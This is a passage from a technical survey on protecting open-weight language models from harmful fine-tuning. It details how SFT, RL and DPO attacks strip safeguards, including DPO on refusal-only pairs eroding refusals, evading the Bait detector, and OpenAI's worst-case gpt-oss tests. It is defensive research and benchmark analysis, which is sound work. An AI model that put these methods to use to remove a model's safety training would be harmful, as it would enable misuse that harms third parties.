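An attacker can get around the sampling problem by using SFT to make the model comply occasionally before switching to RL. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a TokenBuncher model on harmful answers for up to 2,000 SFT steps, saving copies along the way, and attacking each copy with another 100 steps of RL. The attacker could regain some harmfulness, but the model's maths performance fell. TokenBuncher did not keep harmfulness below a fixed threshold, so its protection against this attack depended on that loss of ability.

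To increase that loss, they trained the protected model for 500 steps with part of SEAM, a defence designed so that harmful SFT ruins the model. Even a small amount of harmful SFT then damaged the resulting model considerably. By the time the attack had made it about as harmful as an undefended model after RL, it had lost much of its maths ability.

This combination gives the attacker a difficult trade-off but does not fully resist SFT followed by RL. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still get a model to write in a harmful tone, though the model loses general ability. They measured ability with two sets of maths problems, and a loss of maths performance may not matter to an attacker whose task needs no maths, such as writing threats or abuse. They did not report this attack's WMDP-evil scores, which would have been more relevant to attackers seeking hazardous expertise.

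The SFT settings also affect the result. Feng and colleagues used batches of four examples because larger batches degraded the model too quickly to show the trade-off clearly. This makes their test less damaging to the model, and probably fairer to the attacker, than one that destroys the model at once. A broader search over learning rates and datasets could still find a better balance between harmfulness and ability. The attacker needs only enough SFT to make compliance appear in some groups.

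### Defending a hosted service

A provider that runs the training can interfere with the rewards directly. Huang and colleagues use this in *Bait*, which checks whether a customer's reward function favours harmful answers. The provider first trains a separate model to comply with harmful requests. During the customer's RL run, it secretly replaces some of the sampled responses with answers from this bait model and sends the whole group to be scored. It then compares the average rewards:

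$$\delta = \text{average reward of bait responses} - \text{average reward of the other responses}$$

If $\delta$ is zero or positive, the provider treats the reward function as harmful for that prompt and reverses the sign of every reward. RL then discourages the responses that the attacker wanted to encourage. The provider leaves the bait responses out of the update, so the model does not learn to imitate them.

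TokenBuncher tries to keep harmful differences from appearing, whereas Bait deliberately introduces one to reveal what the customer is rewarding. In the main tests, the provider replaced six of the 24 responses in a group. The attacker used an average of one harmful prompt for every four harmless ones. The harmless prompts trained the model on a number game, household tasks in a text-based world or online shopping.

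| Harmless task | Harmful score, no defence | Harmful score, Bait | Success at harmless task, no defence | Success at harmless task, Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| Household tasks | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Online shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

Bait greatly reduced harmfulness and hardly affected how well the model learned what an honest customer would want it to learn. But the protection was uneven. Across three runs, the harmful score for online shopping varied by about 14 points around its average of 22.0.

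Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on how often detection fails. If there are $\varepsilon$ bait responses in a group of $G$, rewards run from 0 to $C$, and bait responses earn $b$ more on average, the probability of missing a harmful reward function is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{\min(\varepsilon,\,G-\varepsilon)\,b^2}{2C^2}\right)$$

With six bait responses, rewards from 0 to 10 and a gap of 7, this gives 46%. The guarantee is therefore weak at this group size, even with a large gap, and the evidence for Bait is mainly experimental.

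An attacker who knows about Bait might try to recognise the bait responses by their unusually high rewards and report a score of zero for them. Huang and colleagues tested this and found that detection failed more often, but at most about 30% of the time. This tactic also gave zeros to some of the model's own most harmful responses, which the attacker needs to reinforce.

Bait protects only training that the provider runs, so it is not a form of immunisation.

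## Whether existing defences hold against DPO

Reward Neutralization and TokenBuncher both rely on the attacker having to sample responses from the defended model. A DPO attacker can instead supply the responses, as in SFT, and can also train the model directly against refusing, as in RL. A defence that works against SFT and RL may therefore still fail against DPO.

### Harmful DPO on undefended models

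Yi and colleagues' 2024 label-swapping attack "easily" removes safeguards, according to *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. The paper gives no success rate, so the claim is hard to compare with later results.

The public models it lists show that people use DPO to teach objectionable behaviour, but not how well DPO removes trained refusals. Three of them were made with DPO or reversed DPO. Two of those started from models with no safety training, and the third started from Phi-2, whose only safeguard was its training on safe text.

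Liu and colleagues tested existing defences against DPO on Llama-3-8B, as a comparison for their RL attack. They paired each harmful answer from their SFT attack with a refusal and marked the harmful answer as preferred.

| Attack on Llama-3-8B | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.79% |
| DPO | 42.41% |
| SFT | 84.28% |
| RL (GRPO) | 96.86% |

DPO succeeded less often than ReNeLLM, a jailbreak that rewrites a request and hides it inside another task. ReNeLLM succeeded 70.0% of the time without any training. The DPO model often repeated the harmful prompt instead of answering it. Only the most harmful rating counts as a success, so the model may have stopped refusing in far more than 42% of cases. The paper doesn't report the DPO model's average harmfulness rating or general ability score, which would help to check this.

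Poor tuning of DPO could explain much of the result. Liu and colleagues describe how they tuned SFT and RL but give no settings for DPO, and the results for SFT and RL depended heavily on their settings. At the learning rate chosen for SFT, the success rate on AdvBench was 9.81% after four passes over the data, 87.31% after eight and 74.23% after 20, so SFT would have seemed much weaker than DPO if training had stopped after four passes. RL at ten times its chosen learning rate reached 97.47% after 20 passes and 0% after 100.

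The data did not suit DPO either. The preferred responses came from a different model, and the usual advice in that case is to do a little SFT before DPO. Liu and colleagues do not mention doing so, and they attribute the failure partly to the large difference between the preferred and rejected responses.

The repeated prompts may also reflect a weakness in DPO itself. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, and making the refusal less likely is enough to widen that gap. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens and training makes each of them 20 times less likely. The refusal's log-probability falls by about 60. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to about 0.0025 even if the harmful answer has become no more likely, and the weight on the gradient falls to about 0.5% of its starting value. The model has then learned to avoid the refusal without learning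 what to write instead.

The model may have learned from the preferred answers to use the prompt as a replacement. Liu and colleagues used SFT to train models on answers from the same source, and those models typically began by acknowledging and restating the request, so the training answers probably did too. DPO may have taught the model this opening, where compliance and refusal first differ, but little of what came after it. Measuring the probabilities of the training responses would help to test this guess.

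One run on one model cannot show that DPO is a weak attack. Liu and colleagues cite *Evaluating defences against unsafe feedback in RLHF* (Rosati, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) as showing that harmful training with methods such as PPO and DPO can be more destructive than harmful SFT. For a defender, 42.41% is already far too high for a model that started below 2%, and it is best treated as a minimum for what DPO can achieve on this model.

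### Likelihood displacement

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one, an effect known as likelihood displacement. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. After a small first step of plain gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, these log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx \frac{\eta\beta}{2}\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) \approx \frac{\eta\beta}{2}\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

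The preferred response becomes less likely if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is greater than $\|g_w\|^2$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response has the longer one. For example, if $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and their cosine similarity is 0.8, then $g_w\cdot g_l = 1.6$. In units of $\eta\beta/2$, the preferred log-probability falls by 0.6 and the rejected one by 2.4. The gap widens by 1.8, so the loss decreases although both responses have become less likely. Some other response must then become more likely, and the DPO loss does not determine which one.

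Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) proved in *Smaug* that the DPO loss allows the preferred response to become less likely. They also saw this happen during training on common datasets, especially when the two responses in a pair differed by only a few edits.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning. In a simple experiment, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In a more realistic one, the researchers used DPO on pairs of Llama-3-8B's own responses to teach it to refuse unsafe prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The training instead lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

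The researchers traced the effect to pairs with similar internal representations. If $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the sums of the model's final hidden representations over the tokens of each response, their similarity score is

$$h_w\cdot h_l - \|h_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition above, with representations in place of gradients. A high score means the pair is likely to cause displacement, and removing high-scoring pairs greatly reduced the loss of refusals.

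A developer can therefore weaken a model's safeguards without using harmful text or mislabelling any pairs. The host of a fine-tuning service can't rely on checking labels alone, because a customer's dataset might contain only refusals, all sensibly ranked, and still produce a model that refuses less often.

Displacement could also interfere with immunisation. The version of TAR that protects refusals uses the DPO loss to judge the model after a simulated attack. This loss can improve while refusals become less likely, as long as the probability of harmful answers falls faster. A defender who uses this loss should also track the probability of refusal.

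Displacement can both help and hinder an attacker. Harmful answers and refusals differ more than two refusals do, so pairing a harmful answer with a refusal should cause less displacement. Any displacement that does occur may still produce useless text, and the repeated prompts in the Llama-3-8B experiment could be an example. Liu and colleagues did not report whether the preferred answers became less likely, so the repetition could also have occurred because those answers became only slightly more likely. An attacker could reduce displacement by adding an SFT term for the preferred answers or by using the method in *Smaug*, which penalises any fall in their probability below the reference model's.

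### Reward Neutralization and preference-based attacks

Cao argues that Reward Neutralization also stops preference-based methods, citing DPO, because they cannot learn from responses with minimal technical information. All the attacks in the paper use GRPO, so this claim rests on the argument alone. It may seem natural because Cao describes GRPO itself in terms of pairs:

$$\nabla_\theta J \propto \sum_{i,j}\mathbb{I}\big[r(y_i)>r(y_j)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)}$$

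The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when response $y_i$ has a higher reward than $y_j$ and 0 otherwise. Each term raises the probability of one response and lowers that of another, much as DPO does. However, both responses in this formula come from the model being trained, which ordinary DPO does not require.

Suppose first that the attacker does sample pairs from the defended model. If both responses are the same bare refusal, raising one cancels lowering the other, and DPO learns nothing from the pair. If a pair contains one refusal and one compliant answer, it gives the usual starting push of $\beta/2$. With only these two possible responses, a mixed pair comes up with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the expected push is

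$$2p(1-p)\times\frac{\beta}{2} = \beta p(1-p)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 0.001 when the model complies once in a hundred attempts, and 0.0000001 when it complies once in a million. Cao's claim holds up fairly well here because DPO now depends on rare compliant samples, as RL does.

The claim is less secure when refusals are nearly identical. DPO uses only the ranking of a pair and ignores how much better one response is. Two refusals that differ by a single word therefore get the same starting weight as a refusal paired with a full set of instructions. If the ranking is random, the updates should mostly cancel over many pairs, but they would add up if the ranking consistently favoured slightly more informative refusals.

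Pairs of near-identical refusals are also the kind that caused displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The refusals in that experiment were probably more varied than a Reward Neutralization model's, so such a model might not lose safety in the same way. Still, the experiment shows that DPO can substantially change a model's behaviour even when most pairs contain no harmful response.

The argument fails when the attacker supplies the pairs, because making the model's own refusals uninformative does not remove information from answers that someone else wrote. The starting push is then $\beta/2$, or 0.05 with $\beta = 0.1$, however rarely the model complies. This is about 50 times the expected push from sampled pairs when $p = 0.01$, and about 500,000 times when $p = 0.000001$.

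Uniform refusals may even help this attacker. If a model nearly always refuses with the same sentence, preference pairs with that sentence as the rejected response train directly against what the model would have written. A model that refuses in many different ways may keep its other refusals when the probability of one is lowered.

A model trained with Reward Neutralization could still resist DPO on supplied preference pairs for some other reason, such as an effect of the defensive training on its weights, but Cao's argument gives no grounds to expect this.

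### TokenBuncher under DPO

The same reasoning applies to TokenBuncher, but here it is entirely inference because Feng and colleagues ran only harmless DPO on their protected model. Low entropy should protect against DPO on pairs sampled from the protected model, at least while those samples remain nearly identical. It does not limit DPO's initial update when the attacker supplies a harmful answer.

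The Token Noiser might slow such an attack. In the earlier example, the model began its response with "I" in 99.99% of cases and with "Sure" in 0.008%. For the two to become equally likely, the logit of "Sure" would have to rise by about 9.4 relative to that of "I". If the Noiser left "I" at 99% and spread the remaining 1% evenly over 150,000 tokens, the required rise would be about 16.5.

If this token were the only difference between the two responses, DPO's push with $\beta = 0.1$ would fall from 0.05 at the start to about 0.028 after a gain of 9.4 and 0.016 after a gain of 16.5. The attack therefore has further to go and slows as it proceeds, but the push stays well above zero.

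The Noiser's main advantage against RL is that making the refusal less likely mostly produces random tokens. A DPO attacker does not have to rely on those tokens, because the preferred response specifies which tokens to make more likely. If the logits were independent, the random tokens would gain nothing from the first update.

A real model's logits are not independent, so the attack could still damage its general ability. TokenBuncher models lost maths ability when Feng and colleagues trained them on harmful answers with SFT, and half of a DPO update is an SFT update. Harmful DPO would therefore most likely also restore some of the model's harmfulness and remove some of its ability. Adding SEAM's trap should increase the loss of ability to the extent that DPO moves the weights in the same direction as SFT.

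### Variants of DPO

Researchers have developed many alternatives to the standard DPO loss, and an attacker who controls the training can use any of them.

| Variant | Change from DPO | Likely effect in harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap between the two responses | Training has a stopping point, which the attacker sets |
| KTO | Learns from single responses marked as good or bad | The attacker does not need pairs |
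| ORPO | Adds the full SFT loss on preferred responses and drops the reference model | The attack behaves more like SFT, with less displacement |
| SimPO | Compares average log-probabilities per token, without a reference model | The push starts stronger if refusals are much more likely than compliance |
| Online DPO | Samples new pairs from the current model during training | The attack is weak when compliance is rare |

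IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error. If $h$ is the amount by which training has widened the gap in log-probability between the two responses, the loss is

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, training raises the gap to 5 and then stops. In the two-response example, this multiplies the odds of compliance by about 148. A model that starts at $p = 0.01$ ends at about 60%, but one that starts at $p = 0.000001$ ends at 0.015%. A defence that makes compliance very rare would therefore work against IPO at this setting. The attacker can avoid the limit by choosing a smaller $\tau$, just as an RL attacker can reduce the KL penalty.

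SimPO differs from DPO most when a model is reluctant to comply. DPO starts every pair at a weight of one half, whereas SimPO gives a pair more weight the more strongly the model prefers the refusal. That weight approaches one when the preference is strong, so the preference does not weaken SimPO's early updates.

Of these methods, only online DPO depends on sampling in the way that RL does. A defence that works against GRPO might therefore also work against online DPO, but its success is little evidence that it would work against the other four.

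### The missing tests

The main evaluations of immunised models did not test harmful DPO, only attacks using SFT, RL or both. Liu and colleagues had already prepared a DPO attack, but they tested T-Vaccine and SafeLoRA only against SFT and RL. They cite the 2025 paper by Rosati, Edkins and colleagues as evidence that defences against SFT often fail against RL. Their summary groups DPO with RL, so it does not show how any defence performed against DPO specifically.

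*TamperBench* has the same gap, as none of its nine attacks uses DPO or a DPO variant. Eight are kinds of supervised fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth targets the model's internal representations.

In the absence of direct results, the way each defence works suggests what to expect.

| Defence | DPO with supplied pairs | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, Booster and TAR's refusal version | Some resistance to raising harmful answers, less to lowering refusals | Depends on how well the defence covers the model's own compliant answers |
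| Vaccine and T-Vaccine | Delay until the internal activations move too far | Similar delay, perhaps longer if training stays near the starting model |
| CTRAP and SEAM | Damage if the update overlaps enough with SFT | Less damage if training takes a different direction |
| Reward Neutralization | Little protection | Protection while the sampled responses are identical |
| TokenBuncher | Slower attack, probably with some loss of ability | Protection while compliant samples are rare |
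| Filtering of pre-training data | Refusals may disappear, and the model gains only the knowledge in the supplied answers | Refusals may disappear, but the knowledge stays missing |

For the defences in the first row, DPO might produce a model that neither refuses nor gives useful answers. The defence would hold back the harmful answers while the other half of the update removed the refusals. The undefended Llama model that repeated its prompts behaved somewhat like this.

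A separate DPO result matters less if the defence already fails against SFT. An attacker who has pairs of harmful answers and refusals can discard the refusals and use SFT on the harmful answers, so a defence that fails against SFT is inadequate against this attacker even if it resists DPO. *TamperBench* suggests that defences usually do fail against SFT. After malicious attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, models protected by Booster and three other defences had average harmfulness scores within 0.04 of the undefended models' on a scale from 0 to 1.

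Retuning the defence helped only against a mild attack. When the researchers limited the attacker to 64 training steps and data that was 2% harmful, a retuned version of Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, the score was at least 0.82 on all three models for every version of Booster and TAR they tuned.

DPO adds most to the threat in two cases. The first is when a defence does resist SFT, because it may have no protection against an update that directly makes refusals less likely. The second is when the attacker has no harmful answers to train on. SFT on refusals would only teach the model to refuse, whereas DPO on pairs of refusals has already cut one safety-trained model's refusal rate by more than half.

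## How to test immunisation across training methods

A defence can hold against one training method and fail against another, so a developer who calls a model immunised needs to say which attacks the claim covers. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare this with safe ratings. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so buyers can judge whether that is enough for them.

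### The four conditions extended

The four original immunisation conditions include a training budget but assume that the attacker uses SFT. The extension below, which is a proposal and not an established standard, keeps these conditions and adds a declared class of attacks.

Let an attack $a$ be one complete training procedure, including its objective, data, reward, settings, random seed and stopping point. It may have several stages, such as SFT followed by RL. Let $a(M^*)$ be the model that results from attacking the immunised model $M^*$, and let $c(a)$ be the cost of the attack. The developer declares a set of objectives $\mathcal{O}$, a set of rewards $\mathcal{R}$ and a budget $B$, which together define the class

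$$\mathcal{A} = \{\,a : a \text{ uses only objectives in } \mathcal{O} \text{ and rewards in } \mathcal{R}, \text{ and } c(a)\le B\,\}$$

Resistance then means that no attack in the class pushes the harmfulness score $f$ above the threshold $\phi$:

$$f\big(a(M^*)\big) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } a\in\mathcal{A}$$

Stopping the same run at a different step counts as a different attack, so the condition also covers every intermediate version of the model. The resistance is weak if $B$ is finite and strong if it is unlimited.

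The developer has to declare the rewards because a defence may work against some and not others. For example, Reward Neutralization has been tested only with a judge whose scores easily tie, and the entropy part of TokenBuncher, used alone, failed once the attacker rewarded entropy. $\mathcal{R}$ should therefore include rewards designed to defeat the defence.

No finite number of tests can confirm a claim about every attack in $\mathcal{A}$, but a single successful attack refutes it. When no attack succeeds, the evidence for the claim is stronger the harder the testers tried to break the model.

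Stability needs little change, because it concerns the model before anyone trains it further. With a tolerance $\tau$ and the capability measure $g$ on harmless reference tasks, it becomes

$$\big|\,g(M, D_{\text{ref}}) - g(M^*, D_{\text{ref}})\,\big| \le \tau$$

Generalisation originally meant resistance to harmful data that the defender had not used. The extended version adds training methods that the defender did not simulate. If $\mathcal{O}_{\text{sim}}$ is the set of objectives that the defender simulated, the condition is

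$$f\big(a(M^*)\big) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } a\in\mathcal{A} \text{ with unseen data and an objective outside } \mathcal{O}_{\text{sim}}$$

Resistance to the whole class of training methods implies resistance to those not simulated during defensive training. Resistance to unseen methods is still useful as a separate condition, because success against a simulated attack is weak evidence of resistance to other attacks. A developer who simulates SFT, DPO and RL has no unseen method left to test, but can train three extra versions of the model, each without one of the simulations, and attack each version with the method it lacks. The results would show how well the defensive training generalises, but would only be indirect evidence about the released model.

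Trainability should cover all three methods too. Let $C_o(M)$ be the lowest cost of bringing model $M$ up to a chosen score on a harmless task with method $o$. The condition is

$$C_o(M^*) \le (1+\epsilon)\,C_o(M) \quad \text{for } o \in \{\text{SFT}, \text{DPO}, \text{RL}\}$$

If RL on a maths task takes 10 processor-hours with the original model and $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the immunised model must reach the same score within 12 processor-hours. A defence that lowers the entropy of the model's responses everywhere might pass this test for SFT but fail it for RL, because RL needs varied responses to learn from.

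Under these conditions, a developer might claim that a model carries out at most 5% of a named set of harmful requests after any sequence of SFT, DPO and GRPO that uses at most 500 processor-hours and 10,000 harmful answers and takes its rewards from publicly available classifiers. Outsiders could test that claim and would know what it doesn't cover.

### Counting the attacker's budget

The original framework measures the budget in training steps, which are not comparable between methods. Feng and colleagues ran GRPO for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and four rollouts per prompt. This generated $100\times32\times4 = 12{,}800$ responses, each of which needed a score. Their SFT attack made two passes over 4,000 examples in batches of 16, which took $2\times4{,}000/16 = 500$ steps. The processor time in the table comes from their attacks on Qwen2.5-7B.

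| Measure | SFT attack | GRPO attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 500 | 100 |
| Responses trained on, counting repeats | 8,000 | 12,800 |
| Responses generated and scored | 0 | 12,800 |
| Harmful answers to obtain | 4,000 | 0 |
| Processor-hours | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The SFT attack takes five times as many steps as the GRPO attack, but the GRPO attack trains on 1.6 times as many responses, and the two use nearly the same processor time. A limit of 200 steps would allow the whole GRPO attack but less than half of the SFT attack. A model might then seem to resist SFT only because the test ended early. A GRPO step with four rollouts per prompt would also count the same under this limit as one with 256.

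A better budget sets separate limits on processor-hours, harmful answers or preference pairs, scoring calls, and any increase in the model's size. The limit on size matters because an attacker can defeat SpecDef by splitting layers, which makes the model several times larger. An attack is within budget only if it meets every limit.

For RL, the result can depend on the number of rollouts. If a defended model complies once in 10,000 attempts, 12,800 rollouts will contain 1.28 compliant responses on average, with about a 28% chance of containing none. A tester who ran the attack once and got none might conclude that the defence blocks RL. Ten times as many rollouts would take about 17 processor-hours on the 7-billion-parameter model and would almost certainly include some compliant responses.

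Searching for good settings also takes compute, and forty trial runs of the GRPO attack would use nearly 70 processor-hours. Someone who copies the best settings afterwards needs only 1.7, and someone who downloads the finished model needs none. A tester should report the compute for the search, to show who could break the model first, and the compute for repeating the successful run, to show who could follow once the settings are known.

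### Two test suites

*TamperBench* comes close to this approach for SFT. For nearly every combination of model and attack, it ran 40 trials with different settings, chosen by a program that learns from earlier trials. It then kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value. The exception was the attack on internal representations, which required too much compute to tune.

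They applied nine attacks to 21 models, five of which had extra defences. At least one attack raised each model's harmfulness above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale while staying within the 10% limit. For 14 of the 21 models, the most harmful attack was a form of fine-tuning that also teaches the model to respond to a jailbreak prompt. Testing only with fine-tuning on plain harmful answers would therefore have understated the danger for most of the models, even among SFT attacks.

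Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure the model throughout an attack instead of only at the end. They train it for 500 steps and test it every 100. Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions in WMDP that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. They multiply the two and average the product over the attack:

$$\mathrm{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\;dt$$

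TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. The published formula omits the division by $T$, but the reported scores, all below 0.4, make sense only if that division is included.

Measuring throughout the attack is useful because models did not decline steadily and sometimes recovered for a while. But averaging the measurements can hide when a model becomes dangerous. Suppose one model has a safety of 0.75 for 400 steps and 0.3 for the last 100, and another has a safety of 0.66 throughout. If both have a capability of 0.6, both get a TRI of 0.396. But if the minimum acceptable safety is 0.6, only the second model would pass. Plotting safety against the resources used in the attack would show the difference.

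The two suites also treat collapse differently. *TamperBench* doesn't count an attack as successful if it ruins the model, which favours defences that make the model collapse. *TamperTest* lowers a model's score if it collapses. TAR's results show how much this matters. In *TamperTest*, its publicly released biology model had the lowest TRI of the 11 models tested (0.145 in the results table, 0.161 in the text), with an average safety of 0.917 but an average capability of only 0.144. In *TamperBench*, a TAR model's worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's.

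TAR's problem is partly a lack of stability. *TamperBench* measured an MMLU-Pro score of about 0.18 for the TAR model before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. A single score such as TRI mixes this initial damage with the damage from the attack. If researchers reported stability and resistance separately, developers could see which needs work.

Small differences in TRI mean little. A model with latent adversarial training, which disturbs internal activations during safety training, scored 0.321, and an undefended model from a slightly later version of Llama scored 0.316. Changing the attack's batch size from eight to four moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that gap. Each benchmark also had only 100 questions.

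Like *TamperBench*, *TamperTest* includes neither DPO nor RL. It trains only on next-token prediction, at a single learning rate. Researchers can add to both suites, and in *TamperBench* they can tune a new attack with the same search program. DPO would be easier to add than RL, which also needs a scoring function and a way of generating rollouts.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reported no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed. OpenAI published such a test the following month, when it released its gpt-oss models. In that test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI attacked a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

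They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good RL software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. After some light tuning, the model refused almost nothing and kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

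They then used RL to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the attacked model scored above 20%, roughly the expert level. Testing only the released model would have missed this ability.

Removing refusals changed cybersecurity scores little because the original model had not refused those tasks. Wallace and colleagues also tried SFT on successful solutions and two ways of using repeated attempts, none of which improved the results by more than four percentage points.

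Overall, the attacked model was less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, the attacked model was sometimes slightly ahead of other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates the risk of gpt-oss relative to them.

These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The case for release depended on what the model could do once its safeguards were removed. OpenAI had filtered the pre-training text and halved the data from several biology datasets, but this seems to have made little difference. After training to remove refusals, o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, did about as well on biology as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expect future open models to need new protections, and mention methods that stop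 people from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks.

Few other published tests assume such a well-resourced attacker, and this one used RL as its main method. But it does not measure resistance, because it gives no curve of harmfulness against training cost. Readers cannot tell whether refusals disappeared after ten dollars' worth of training or ten thousand. A developer testing an immunised model would need that curve, and the same attack run on an undefended version.

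### Small changes that break defences

Testing a defence does not always require a strong attacker. Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR on the models their developers had released, using only the kinds of attack the developers had said the defences could withstand. For RepNoise, they kept the original code, data, settings and harmfulness measure, but shuffled the training data and ran each attack five times with different random seeds.

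The original RepNoise results fell within the range of the new ones, so the original report was accurate. But at the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2 model after the same attack. An attacker could therefore break the defence by repeating the attack a few more times.

TAR also failed under some random seeds when Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on its biology version. Tamirisa and colleagues had called TAR the first method to prove robust in their demanding tests, which included 28 attackers. Running many kinds of attack once each can still miss a weakness that repeated runs would find. Qi and colleagues also got very different results when they switched to another implementation of the same training procedure, slightly changed the attack settings, or changed the format of the test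 prompts.

*TamperBench* cites a 2025 review of tampering research by Casper and colleagues. Developers of defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attacked the defences, even the best ones resisted only several hundred steps.

RL attacks have more sources of randomness than SFT attacks. The order of the data varies in both, but in RL the model also samples its own training responses, and an early compliant response can change the rest of the run. RL implementations also differ in how they handle advantages, long responses and the KL penalty. If reshuffling the data can defeat a defence against SFT, one failed GRPO attack is very weak evidence that the defence resists RL.

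Five unsuccessful runs aren't enough either, because an attack that succeeds in 20% of runs has about a 33% chance of failing in all five. To rule out a success rate above 10% with 95% confidence, a tester would need 29 runs without a success, since $0.9^{29}\approx0.047$. For the GRPO attack on the 7-billion-parameter model, 29 runs would take about 49 processor-hours.

### A test protocol

Testing should start with an undefended copy of the model that has otherwise had the same training as the immunised model, so that any difference in the results comes from the defence. Each attack has to make this copy harmful while leaving it useful. Otherwise, the attack's failure against the immunised model isn't evidence that the defence works. This check matters most for DPO, because the only harmful DPO result with a reported success rate came from a run that may have been badly tuned.

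The tester then tunes every method separately on both models, because settings that work well on the undefended model may work poorly on the immunised one, and an attacker would keep adjusting them. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends trying learning rates from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it. This range is also a good start for DPO and RL, but the tester also needs to tune the coefficient $\beta$ for DPO, and the reward, group size and KL penalty for RL. Each method should get a similar number of processor-hours, rather than the same number of trials or steps. The search should include at least one attack designed by someone who knows how the defence works, as the TokenBuncher tests did.

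The tester should then run the best few settings for each method many times with different seeds. They should report the worst result as well as the average, because an attacker can discard the failed runs and keep the most harmful model. Choosing the worst of many noisy scores exaggerates harmfulness a little, so the tester should retest the most harmful model on new prompts.

Some attacks should combine methods. A little SFT can make a model comply often enough for RL to work, and it can also prepare the model for DPO. The test should also include harmless training before a harmful stage, since switching between harmless and hazardous text got past a version of TAR that had not trained against it. All the stages together should fit within the declared budget, so that a combined attack doesn't get a larger budget than a single-method attack.

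The judge that measures harmfulness must be different from the model that supplies the reward, or answers that exploit the reward model's scoring mistakes will be counted as harmful. The choice of judge matters even in SFT tests. *TamperBench* used two judges to score the same attacks on several defences, including CRL, which pulls the internal representations of harmful prompts closer together. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.85 both with and without CRL. With a smaller judge based on Gemma, it was 0.70 with CRL and 0.76 without. Testers should use at least two judges and have people read a sample of the answers.

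The test also has to measure how well the attacked model performs harmful tasks, because a model that answers every harmful request may still give little useful help. When *TamperBench* dropped its limit on lost ability and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

General benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for this measurement. Across 48 combinations of model and attack in *TamperBench*, changes in MMLU-Pro scores correlated closely with changes in maths and instruction-following, but not with changes in biology research skills. A model could therefore lose much of its general ability and still help with biology research. For specialist harms, the tester needs questions from the relevant field that were not used to train the model in the attack. Some should be worded neutrally, so that low scores reflect missing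 knowledge rather than refusals. For threats or abuse, human raters could judge whether the text would serve its purpose.

The last part of the protocol is to train both models on harmless tasks with SFT, DPO and RL. These runs test whether the immunised model can still learn, and they help to explain a failed attack. If the immunised model cannot learn a harmless task either, the defence has blocked training in general. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends tasks that the model does badly at first, because otherwise there is no improvement to measure.

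The tester should measure harmfulness again after the harmless training. In *TamperBench*, two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless text left an undefended Llama-3-8B model with an average harmfulness score of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for the version with CRL. CRL gave no advantage against malicious training when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. A defence that does nothing to stop an attacker may therefore still be worth having for customers who damage the safeguards by accident, but the developer should claim only that it protects against accidental damage.

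### The cost of testing and the risk of publishing

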